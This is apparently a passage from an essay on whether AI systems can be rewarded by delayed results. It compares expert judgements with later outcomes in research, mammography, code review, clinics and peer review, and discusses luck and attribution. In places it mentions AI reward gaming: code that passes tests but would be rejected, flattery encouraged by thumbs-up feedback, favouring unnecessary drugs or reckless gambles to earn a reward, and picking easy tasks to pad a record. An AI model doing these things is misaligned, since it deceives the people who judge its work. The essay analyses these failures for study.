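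Wentworth's main lesson from his failed prediction was that a measure chosen in advance usually fails to capture what one wanted to measure, especially on the first try. Anyone who promises an AI a reward for a later result has to choose a measure in advance.

His test also couldn't show what buyers notice, because it measured only the machine. With one hose, the room reached about 66°F when it was about 85°F outdoors. A commenter who had designed consumer products argued that this was colder than he would want, so the machine had done its job. Others said a second hose would cost more than $20 once the maker added another fan and a bigger window fitting. One owner knew about two-hose machines but bought a one-hose model because it was cheaper, easier to set up and available on a hot day.

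Another commenter found that of the 694 air conditioner models listed with a number of hoses at a large Dutch retailer, only 3 had two. He took this as strong evidence that the market meets people's needs, since Dutch buyers use air conditioners for only a few days a year. But the shop would stock the same machines if buyers didn't notice the defect in one-hose models. RTINGS's *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review* later found a two-hose machine about as mediocre as a one-hose rival, although the two models differ in more than their hoses.

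A reader with a different kind of air conditioner had an experience closer to what Wentworth described. He paid extra for a more efficient model only because it was quieter, and assumed the efficiency claims were exaggerated. It saved him more than $15 a month, and he said he would have made the purchase a priority if he had known. He had no way to see what the old machine was costing him until he replaced it.

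The dispute shows fairly well that people can remain unsure how large a defect is even after years of use and a page of five-star ratings. It is weaker evidence that buyers are making a mistake, and Wentworth admits he cherry-picked the example. Still, if Byrnes promised an AI a reward for designing a machine that cools his bedroom, he would give the reward for either design, and waiting another year wouldn't help him tell which one he had.

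### How to place a new task

The three classes are easier to apply to a product's attributes than to the whole product. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of economic theory, recommends using the terms "search" and "experience" this way. The same approach works for AI tasks.

Two copies of a piece of work might be identical except that one has a particular fault. If the person who decides the reward receives one of them without knowing which, the fault becomes visible when she can tell which copy she has.

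- If she could tell before using it, she is dealing with a search good and has no need to wait.
- If she could tell by using it during the waiting period, she is dealing with an experience good and can rely on the result.
- If she still couldn't tell at the end of the waiting period, she is dealing with a credence good, and needs an expert, a deliberate test or a comparison.

She receives only one copy because buyers usually do. Somebody with only one of two air conditioners doesn't know how cool the room could have been, though they might feel the difference if they had both.

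Whether a fault becomes visible depends on who is looking and how long they wait, as well as on the work. An engineer can spot the air conditioner's defect in the shop by counting the hoses. The faulty interest program becomes an experience good if the waiting period includes a leap year. The test also works only for faults that somebody has thought of, and Wentworth's deeper worry is about problems that nobody yet knows enough to recognise.

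The plan for the fourth bakery has parts in all three classes. The owner can see on a first reading whether it leaves the shop unstaffed on Sundays. After a few months of trading, she will know whether two people can cope with the Saturday queue. But she can't learn from a year of healthy takings whether another site would have earned twice as much, or whether the recommended insurance would pay out after a fire. If she rewards the AI only for the takings, it has good reason to get the staffing right but no reason to work on the insurance.

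## Expert ratings compared with later results

Anyone who rewards work by its results relies on them to reveal the faults an expert would have caught. Several research teams have checked how well results do this by collecting both an expert judgement and a later result or test for the same kind of work. Whether the result or the expert revealed more depended largely on the kind of fault.

### Faults that showed up only later

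In an experiment at Stanford, experts rated ideas for research on language models and judged those from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet significantly more novel than those from human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry the ideas out. They gave each researcher one idea at random without revealing its source; 19 ideas came from humans and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers about them. A panel of 58 experts, also unaware of the sources, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

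| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas led on every measure before the experiments but trailed on all of them afterwards. Their final deficit could be due to chance, because there were only 43 projects. The evidence that their scores fell more steeply is much stronger, because comparing each idea's scores before and after the experiments removes the large differences in quality between ideas. Si and colleagues also assigned the ideas at random instead of picking the highest-rated ones, so the fall isn't just the drop expected when ideas are chosen for their high scores.

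Early scores correlated only weakly with later ones on most measures, and the AI ideas that most excited the first reviewers tended to excite the later reviewers less.

The first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work. One wrote that a project would deserve publication if its experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. The later reviewers could look at the experiments. One of them saw that an elaborate AI-designed method for making a model more empathetic did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. The later reviewers also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy use of computing, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

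Some ideas also became weaker as they were carried out. Six of the AI's proposals called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, ratings of the AI's ideas still fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas.

The later scores are expert judgements too. Si and colleagues compared scores from experts who saw only a proposal with scores from experts who also saw about 100 hours of experimental work. The comparison is good evidence that waiting helps experts, but not that it can replace them. The experiments also required skilled people. Of the 66 researchers who signed up to carry out an idea, 23 dropped out, nearly all for personal reasons.

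Breast screening provides a later result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the original work. Radiologists read a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether the woman needs more tests. If they find nothing and she is diagnosed with breast cancer before her next screening, or within two years, doctors call it an interval cancer.

A Swedish trial called MASAI used interval cancers to assess radiologists who worked with AI. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening* reports that the investigators randomly divided 105,915 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

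The investigators knew how many cancers the readers had found long before they knew how many the readers had missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which could show only that readers with AI weren't finding fewer cancers. In the full trial, readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

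The missed cancers took another two years to emerge. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators set out to show that AI support was at most 20% worse than usual practice, and the interval's upper limit, 18% worse, just meets that standard. They did not show that AI support reduced interval cancers.

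The investigators could use both counts to calculate the share of cancers the readers had caught. For the AI group this is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for the other group in epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). Even an expert couldn't have calculated either figure on the day of the screening, because nobody yet knew about the cancers the readers had missed.

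Interval cancer rates don't show how many of the extra detections helped patients. Readers with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 emerged between screenings. Some of the rest would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. According to the position paper, the extra detections mostly helped, because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But if a woman is well two years later, that doesn't show whether early treatment saved her or she never needed it. AJMC, a healthcare news outlet, also notes that the trial covered one country and a single round of screening.

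An interval cancer doesn't prove that a reader made a mistake either, since a tumour can grow after a mammogram that showed no sign of cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who had developed interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%) and none in the other 82. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists sort 429 Swedish cases in a similar way, with a middle category for minimal signs. A clinic can use the later diagnosis to choose which mammograms to re-examine, but a radiologist has to decide whether the first reader was at fault.

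### Faults that only the experts saw

In software, experts sometimes notice things that the results don't show. Open-source projects have maintainers, programmers who decide whether to add proposed changes to the code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from such projects, and it scores AI solutions with automatic tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wanted to know how often maintainers would accept the solutions that passed.

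For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR rescaled the AI results to count 68% as 100%. On that scale, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

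The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards. Other changes had passed the tests but broke something elsewhere in the program or didn't properly fix the problem. METR also roughly estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

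Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for judging other solutions. METR looked for wrongly rejected solutions and found them for only one of 27 problems, though it hadn't chosen those problems at random.

Automatic tests, like delayed outcomes, show what happens when somebody runs the code, though tests give results immediately. Some of the faults the tests missed would also take users a long time to notice. Untidy code, for example, can work well for customers for years while adding hours to programmers' work each time they change it.

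METR didn't track what would have happened to the rejected code, so some of the objections may have been matters of taste. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. But taste probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the models' scores were still only about half their test scores even when METR counted any change that a maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to acceptable. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Newer models may also do better.

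In a study in Kenya, doctors saw an improvement in care that patients' reports didn't clearly show. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool checks an officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, paid for the study and helped analyse it.

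A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the AI tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance.

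The physicians found far more going wrong than the patients reported. The tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100, a 12.7% reduction. The physicians must therefore have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool. Yet more than 95% of the patients who answered were feeling better within about a week. Many of them would probably have recovered from a cough or an upset stomach whatever the officer prescribed.

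On one measure, inappropriate care looked better than appropriate care. Among patients who had received inappropriate drugs, 7.9% went elsewhere for more treatment, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues, who looked for this pattern only after the trial, suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they felt they needed. Rewarding an AI whenever a patient didn't go elsewhere would give it an incentive to recommend unnecessary antibiotics, much as OpenAI's thumbs-up signal encouraged flattery.

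The physicians' ratings had weaknesses too. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error. The physicians also judged care from the written record, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial of the tool. This trial followed patients much more completely, losing only 90 of about 9,700, and counted how often treatment failed within 14 days. An expert panel decided which cases were failures, so even this result depended on experts. The panel also reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the AI group better on diagnosis, treatment plans and notes.

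Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. Both differences could have been due to chance. The adjustment probably changed which group did better because the groups were distributed so unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585.

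The second trial somewhat supports the suspicion that notes improved more than care. Officers with the tool were no better at using antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever, or at diagnosing high blood pressure. But the antibiotics comparison covered only 315 patients, and across the whole trial, patients in the AI group spent slightly less on antibiotics.

Individual cases showed faults that were not visible in the averages. During the first trial, Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer who did not have access to the tool. It was running in the background and had flagged the case several times. An infant in the AI group died after the tool repeatedly recommended oxygen, but the officer may not have seen the alerts. The deaths were hard to miss, but Penda's reviewers had to work out what might have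 prevented them.

### Reviewers' scores and later citations

Expert ratings of scientific papers can be compared with much later results. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions, and its chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of them to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that another team repeated the experiment in 2021 and again found that a second round of reviewing would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

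Disagreement among reviewers shows that at least one was wrong, but not which one. So Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, counted how often other papers had cited each submission seven years later. They compared these counts with the reviewers' ratings using a correlation, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

| Reviewers' judgement | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
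|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Quality score | 680 rejected, published elsewhere or posted online | 0.22 |
| Potential for major impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones. This overstates how well they identified weak papers, since the correlation of 0.22 between their scores and citations accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citations. Only two accepted papers have more citations than the most-cited rejected paper.

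The impact score is the fairest test, because reviewers used it to judge directly whether a paper might have a major impact. It predicted citations only slightly. Surprisingly, the best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing explains this, since it could make reviewers more confident and attract citations.

Citations measure a paper's influence, which the reviewers mostly failed to predict, but not whether the paper is correct. Researchers may cite a flawed paper hundreds of times and ignore a sound one on an unfashionable topic. Acceptance by a leading conference probably also attracts citations, so the reviewers' decisions may have affected the citation counts used to check those decisions. Training an AI on citation counts would therefore reward clear writing and popular subjects, whether or not the findings were true.

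### What experts and results each miss

| Work | What the experts missed at first | What the later result or the tests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | Methods that didn't work, high computing costs | Not measured, because experts also scored the results |
| Mammograms | Tumours that were overlooked or not yet visible | Unnecessary treatment, and whether the reader was at fault |
| Code | Not measured | Untidy code, damage elsewhere in the program, some failed fixes |
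| Clinic visits | Nothing that the patients' reports clearly revealed | Most of the treatment errors, including unnecessary drugs |
| Conference papers | Which papers would become influential | Whether a paper was correct |

Experts were least accurate when they had to predict something that nobody could yet observe, such as the result of an experiment. Judging work by its later results worked worst when the harm was rare or slow, or fell on somebody else. For example, a patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic usually feels fine, but other people face a slightly greater risk from resistant bacteria.

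These examples fit the economists' classes fairly well. A research method is an experience good, and an antibiotic prescription is often a credence good, since most patients recover with or without the drug. For a maintainer, the tidiness of code is closer to a search good.

Experts also produced or interpreted many of the later results. They scored the finished research projects, decided which treatments had failed, and re-examined the mammograms of women with interval cancers. The citation counts and automatic tests did not need experts once they were set up, but they missed much of what the reviewers were looking for. Byrnes's bank balance is unusual because it is easy to read and also measures something close to what he wants.

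### When finding no difference counts against the experts

In both Kenyan trials, experts judged care to be better, but there was no clear difference in patient outcomes. The errors that the experts counted may not have mattered much, or their effect on patients may have been too small for trials of this size to detect.

In the first trial, the physicians found about 13% fewer treatment errors. If treatment errors caused every case in which a patient didn't feel better, and these cases fell in proportion to the errors, the share of patients not feeling better would have dropped from 4.3% to about 3.7% (4.3 × 0.87), close to the 3.8% that Penda's callers found. But a drop that small could also be chance, so the calls neither confirm the physicians' ratings nor count against them.

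The second trial supports the same conclusion. Its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher odds, so the data are compatible with either a 13% reduction or no reduction. The trial is evidence against the tool halving treatment failures. Treatment failed less often than Agweyu and colleagues had expected, which made a modest benefit harder to detect. For hospital admissions and deaths, they cite an estimate that detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients.

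The length of the wait also limits what a result can show. A patient whose high blood pressure goes unnoticed will usually feel no worse two weeks later, so a 14-day trial can't show that missing it was harmless. Waiting longer or collecting more data won't fix a measure that rewards the wrong thing. Patients sought care elsewhere less often after getting drugs they didn't need, so a low rate of outside care wouldn't show that a physician was wrong to object to the drugs.

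Citations are better evidence against the experts. They rose with the quality scores of rejected papers and with the reviewers' confidence, so they aren't just noise. Cortes and Lawrence had 414 accepted papers, enough to detect even a fairly weak relationship between quality scores and citations, and their figures suggest that the true correlation among these papers was very probably below 0.15. This is reasonable evidence that the scores couldn't pick out the most influential accepted papers, although those papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any relationship harder to see. It is much weaker evidence that the reviewers misjudged how careful the papers were, because careful papers needn't become popular.

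MASAI reduced the ambiguity by setting a limit in advance on how much worse a result would be acceptable. It found no significant difference in interval cancers and could also rule out an increase of more than 20%. This required more than 100,000 women because only about 175 interval cancers occurred in the whole trial.

Someone giving rewards can rarely wait for so much data. If Penda had paid its officers a bonus for every patient who felt better after eight days, officers without the tool would still have earned it on more than nine in ten of the visits where the physicians found a treatment error. This holds even if every patient who felt no better had been affected by such an error.

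## Telling good work from luck

A result can measure the right thing and still mislead, because success also depends on luck. Suppose that 70% of bakeries opened on sound plans survive their first year, and so do 40% of those opened on poor plans. An owner who thinks her AI system's plan is equally likely to be sound or poor should become about 64% confident that it is sound if the shop survives (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.4)) and 33% confident if it closes. One result is hardly enough evidence to let the system plan ten more shops unchecked. If five out of five shops survived, she should be 94% confident in the system's plans, assuming that they are either all sound or all poor and that each shop's luck is independent of the others'.

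### Outcome bias

People tend to read too much into a single result. Outcome bias means rating a decision by how it turned out, even when the rater already knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in experiments with undergraduates.

In the first experiment, 20 students rated the thinking behind medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated versions of the case that differed only in whether he survived. In a later experiment, 40 students rated choices between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel decided the gamble, so the chooser couldn't have known more than the students did.

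| Decision | Scale | Rating after a good outcome | Rating after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician goes ahead with the operation | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses the operation himself | −3 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Man takes the gamble | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Man takes the sure $200 | −30 to 30 | 15.1 (the gamble would have lost) | 9.3 (the gamble would have won) |

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether they should have taken outcomes into account. Seven said no, but they had still rated the successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but the ratings of all four showed the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this experiment with 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

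In another of the original experiments, students also predicted how competent each physician would be in future. Their predictions were about three points out of 100 higher, on average, after good outcomes. An owner makes the same kind of prediction when she decides whether to trust an AI with more work.

But the students knew the odds, whereas an owner who relies on results because she can't judge her AI's work does not. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are legitimate evidence when the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't, when the judge has little else to go on, and especially when the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. All three can be true of an owner and her AI. She is right to consider the result, but she is likely to give it too much weight.

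### How long a trader has to trade

Results separate skill from luck slowly, even in a trading account. Such an account seems ideal for judging an AI because it produces a new result every day that anybody can read.

A trader's excess return is what she earns above a benchmark, such as the interest on a safe bank deposit. Her Sharpe ratio is her average yearly excess return divided by the standard deviation of those returns, which measures how much they vary from year to year. If she beats the deposit by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points, her ratio is 0.5.

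Over several years, some of the good and bad luck cancels out. If each year's luck is independent, the average over T years has a standard deviation √T times smaller than that of a single year. The t-statistic divides the average by this smaller figure:

t = average ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

Researchers often treat a t-statistic of 2 as reasonable evidence of skill, because an unskilled trader would do that well only about 2% of the time. A trader with average luck reaches it in (2 ÷ Sharpe ratio)² years, which is 16 years for a ratio of 0.5, four years for a ratio of 1 and one year for a ratio of 2. About half of equally skilled traders would fall short of 2 in that time, so identifying skill reliably takes even longer.

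Checking the account more often doesn't help. Daily results give more data points, but skill affects each one less relative to luck, and the two effects cancel out.

The table applies the formula to shorter periods, assuming that returns follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). An unskilled trader would be ahead of the benchmark half the time over any period.

| Trading period | Sharpe ratio needed to reach t = 2 | Chance that a trader with a ratio of 1 is ahead |
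|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10.2 | 58% |
| 6 weeks | 5.9 | 63% |
| 4 months | 3.5 | 72% |
| 1 year | 2 | 84% |
| 4 years | 1 | 98% |

Recent contests between AI models belong near the top of this table. In Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks in four contests, starting each with $10,000. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Grok 4.20 won, gaining 12% on average and making money in all four contests, as ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports. A month earlier, in the previous season, a Grok model came fifth out of six, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The newer model may be better, but two weeks of trading isn't enough to distinguish improvement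 from luck. The four profits are also weaker evidence of skill if the same rise in technology stocks produced them all.

Longer tests aren't much better at separating skill from luck. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, ranks about ten models after six weeks of live currency trading, though the test is continuing. *StockBench* (2025) covers four months and concludes that AI agents can trade profitably, since most beat a strategy of buying and holding stocks. That strategy returned 0.4%, and several agents returned more than 2%. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that sets its chance variations. On average, two runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart. Wang tested different markets, so the comparison is rough, but a different seed could easily produce a two-point lead.

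Picking the winner afterwards makes luck a bigger problem. If eight unskilled traders compete and their luck is independent, there is a 17% chance that at least one reaches a t-statistic of 2 (1 − 0.977⁸). At least one will almost certainly beat the benchmark. The blog Flat Circle counted 11 such contests between AI models, according to Business Standard. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

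Some faults show up quickly. In one Alpha Arena contest, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades while Grok made 158. Fees on that many trades cost money whatever the market does, so two weeks may be enough to expose a model that trades too much. Wang also found that adding a single rule about holding cash reduced one agent's share in stocks by 30.3 points, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs. An owner could therefore learn within days whether an agent follows her rules, but might wait years to learn whether it picks stocks well.

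### Luck and the reward button

Luck is less of a problem for Byrnes's arrangement than for these contests. His AI's goal is to get the button pressed, so it should choose the plan with the best chance of success. Bad luck can make a good plan fail, but it gives the AI no reason to choose a worse one. If the plan succeeds, Byrnes gets his money whether the cause was skill or luck.

However, a reward for reaching a fixed target encourages gambling. Suppose one strategy almost always turns the $100,000 into $50 million, while another has a 1% chance of producing $1 billion and otherwise loses everything. The gamble yields only $10 million on average, but the AI would choose it because the safer strategy never gets the button pressed.

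Reaching the target is also weaker evidence of skill than one might expect. If 16,384 people each gave an AI $100,000, and each AI bet everything, double or nothing, on each of 14 fair coin tosses, on average one AI would finish with more than $1.6 billion. Its owner could reasonably press the button, but would be foolish to give the AI another $100,000.

### Failures that hardly ever happen

Showing that failures are rare takes many results, even if every result is clear. Suppose an AI fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a record, the 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate that would make the record only 5% likely. For reasonably large n, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

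After one clean result, the owner can't rule out a failure rate of 90%, using the exact formula. After 30, she can rule out a rate above about 10%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 clean results. If there is a single failure, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of results, and she needs about 4,700 results.

These figures assume that somebody discovers every failure. If people discover only a third of them, the owner is measuring the rate of discovered failures, which is a third of the true rate. Her upper bound on the true rate is then about 9/n, and she needs about 9,000 clean results. If people discover only a tenth, she needs 30,000. She can't learn the discovery rate from a clean record, so she has to get it from another source, such as researchers' estimates for corporate fraud.

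A business with many customers can collect 9,000 results in a week, but they may not be independent. If an AI drafts 9,000 leases with the same faulty flood clause and the year is dry, all of them will look sound. The large number of leases adds little evidence about the clause, because they all went through the same dry year.

The AI also has to stay the same while the results come in. If its developer replaces the model every few months, the owner must either start counting again or assume that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one. The old record can't justify that assumption, though somebody who understands the change might be able to.

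### Who gets the credit

In practice, many people and programs contribute to a piece of work, so the result has to be traced to the part that caused it. Suppose ten contributors each have a 5% chance of making a mistake that ruins a project. The project will fail about 40% of the time. If it does, the chance that any particular contributor made such a mistake rises only from 5% to about 12% (0.05 ÷ 0.40), so penalising all ten would mostly punish contributors who did nothing wrong.

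In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company announced a target of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from before the announcement until April 2026. By then, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

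It is harder to say how much of that was due to AI. The developers who adopted it early had already been far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using developers whose AI use hadn't changed to account for other changes at the company. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other methods gave much smaller average effects, and only one of those effects was even weakly distinguishable from zero, but He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

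Three major AI models came out during the study, and output rose after each, but He and colleagues couldn't attribute the gain to particular models. When they pretended that another model had come out in August 2025, their method gave it an equally large effect. Developers had been using AI more every month, which hid any difference between the models. A company that wanted to reward the most helpful model would have had no basis for choosing one.

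Code quality is even harder to trace. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly as a share of the total. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

The company was also changing how it checked code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. A programmer reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a flat revert rate could mean that the code was as good as before, or that it was worse and people noticed fewer of the problems. When a bad change gets through, the fault might lie with the developer, the AI that wrote it, the AI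 that reviewed it or the colleague who approved it without comment.

### From code to profits

The further a result is from the AI's own work, the more other things affect it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people were using it. They estimate that all the AI tools together increased commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

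Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, since somebody still has to review the code and prepare the release. The tools also differ in how much of the process they cover. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because these can't release software directly.

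In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data fit both explanations. Anyone who rewarded coding agents by downloads therefore couldn't tell whether an app had few downloads because of bad code or slow marketing.

Smaller effects also take far more data to detect. If releases and commits varied equally from one developer to the next, detecting a 30% rise would take about 36 times as many developers as detecting a 180% rise, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size.

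Profit is an even more distant outcome of AI work. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people at organisations of all sizes. 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it. The latter share had hardly changed in a year, although the share whose organisations were using AI on a large scale had risen from 38% to 44%.

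This is weak evidence that AI isn't improving profits. Workers may overestimate how much it helps them, or real savings may be too small to notice among changes in prices, wages and demand. The 37% is also an opinion, since nobody surveyed could see how their company would have done without AI. Even people who reported no effect on total profit saw financial effects in particular departments, where fewer other causes affect the results.

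### Comparisons that cancel out luck

Good work is much easier to tell from luck when there are many similar tasks. Suppose a shop's current AI system resolves 50% of customer complaints and a new one would resolve 60%. With about 400 complaints for each system, the shop would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. If the new system would resolve only 52%, the shop would need about 10,000 complaints for each. A large online shop could handle that many in a week, and wouldn't need an expert to read the replies.

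The shop should assign the complaints at random. If staff send the hard ones to the system they trust more, that system may end up with the worse record even if it is better. Random assignment also stops an AI from improving its record by choosing easy tasks.

A comparison group helps correct for luck that everybody shares. If a thousand copies of a trading agent buy stocks in a rising market, they will all make money, and their combined profits will be little better evidence of skill than one copy's. Wang therefore compared every decision with random choices from the same day and the same sector of the market, so that a general rise helped both sides equally. He found that agents bought the stocks with the most positive news but earned just as much when he removed the headlines.

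Even a well-run comparison measures only what it was designed to measure. In randomised trials that He and colleagues cite, AI made developers 21–56% faster on isolated tasks, whereas experienced open-source developers in another study were 19% slower with it. A company can't assume that either figure applies to its own code.

For some work, no useful comparison is possible. The bakery owner can't open her fourth shop on two different sites to see which does better, and a company can't repeat a merger several hundred times. Even if a government reformed pensions for a random half of its citizens, it couldn't learn within a year how they would fare in old age. Parts of such work may repeat, though. The bakery's AI might forecast sales every week, and a year of forecasts would show fairly well whether it is good at forecasting, but not whether it chose the right site.

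To judge a single decision of this kind, the bakery owner has to ask what the AI could have known and whether the odds justified its choice. Baron and Hershey gave the students in their experiments those odds in writing, but the owner would need somebody who knows the trade to estimate them.

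## Training on results that arrive late

A developer with thousands of similar tasks, a fair comparison group and a result that measures the right thing can manage the problem of luck. But if the results arrive a year after the work, the developer still has to find a way to use them to improve the model. Carlsmith and Byrnes disagreed about how serious an obstacle this is.

### What each side assumes about learning

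Carlsmith objected to very long-horizon rewards, which depend on events long after the work, because they take time and yield few data points. The time is serial, so extra computers don't shorten it. Byrnes offered the moon landing as a counterexample, and added that by Carlsmith's reasoning, no one could set out to make a billion dollars and succeed.

Carlsmith and Byrnes have different kinds of learning in mind. Carlsmith's objection applies when a model learns the skill from the reward. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned Go this way, and Byrnes accepts in *Reward button alignment* that it needed millions of rewards. A model that learned business this way would need results from a great many finished businesses.

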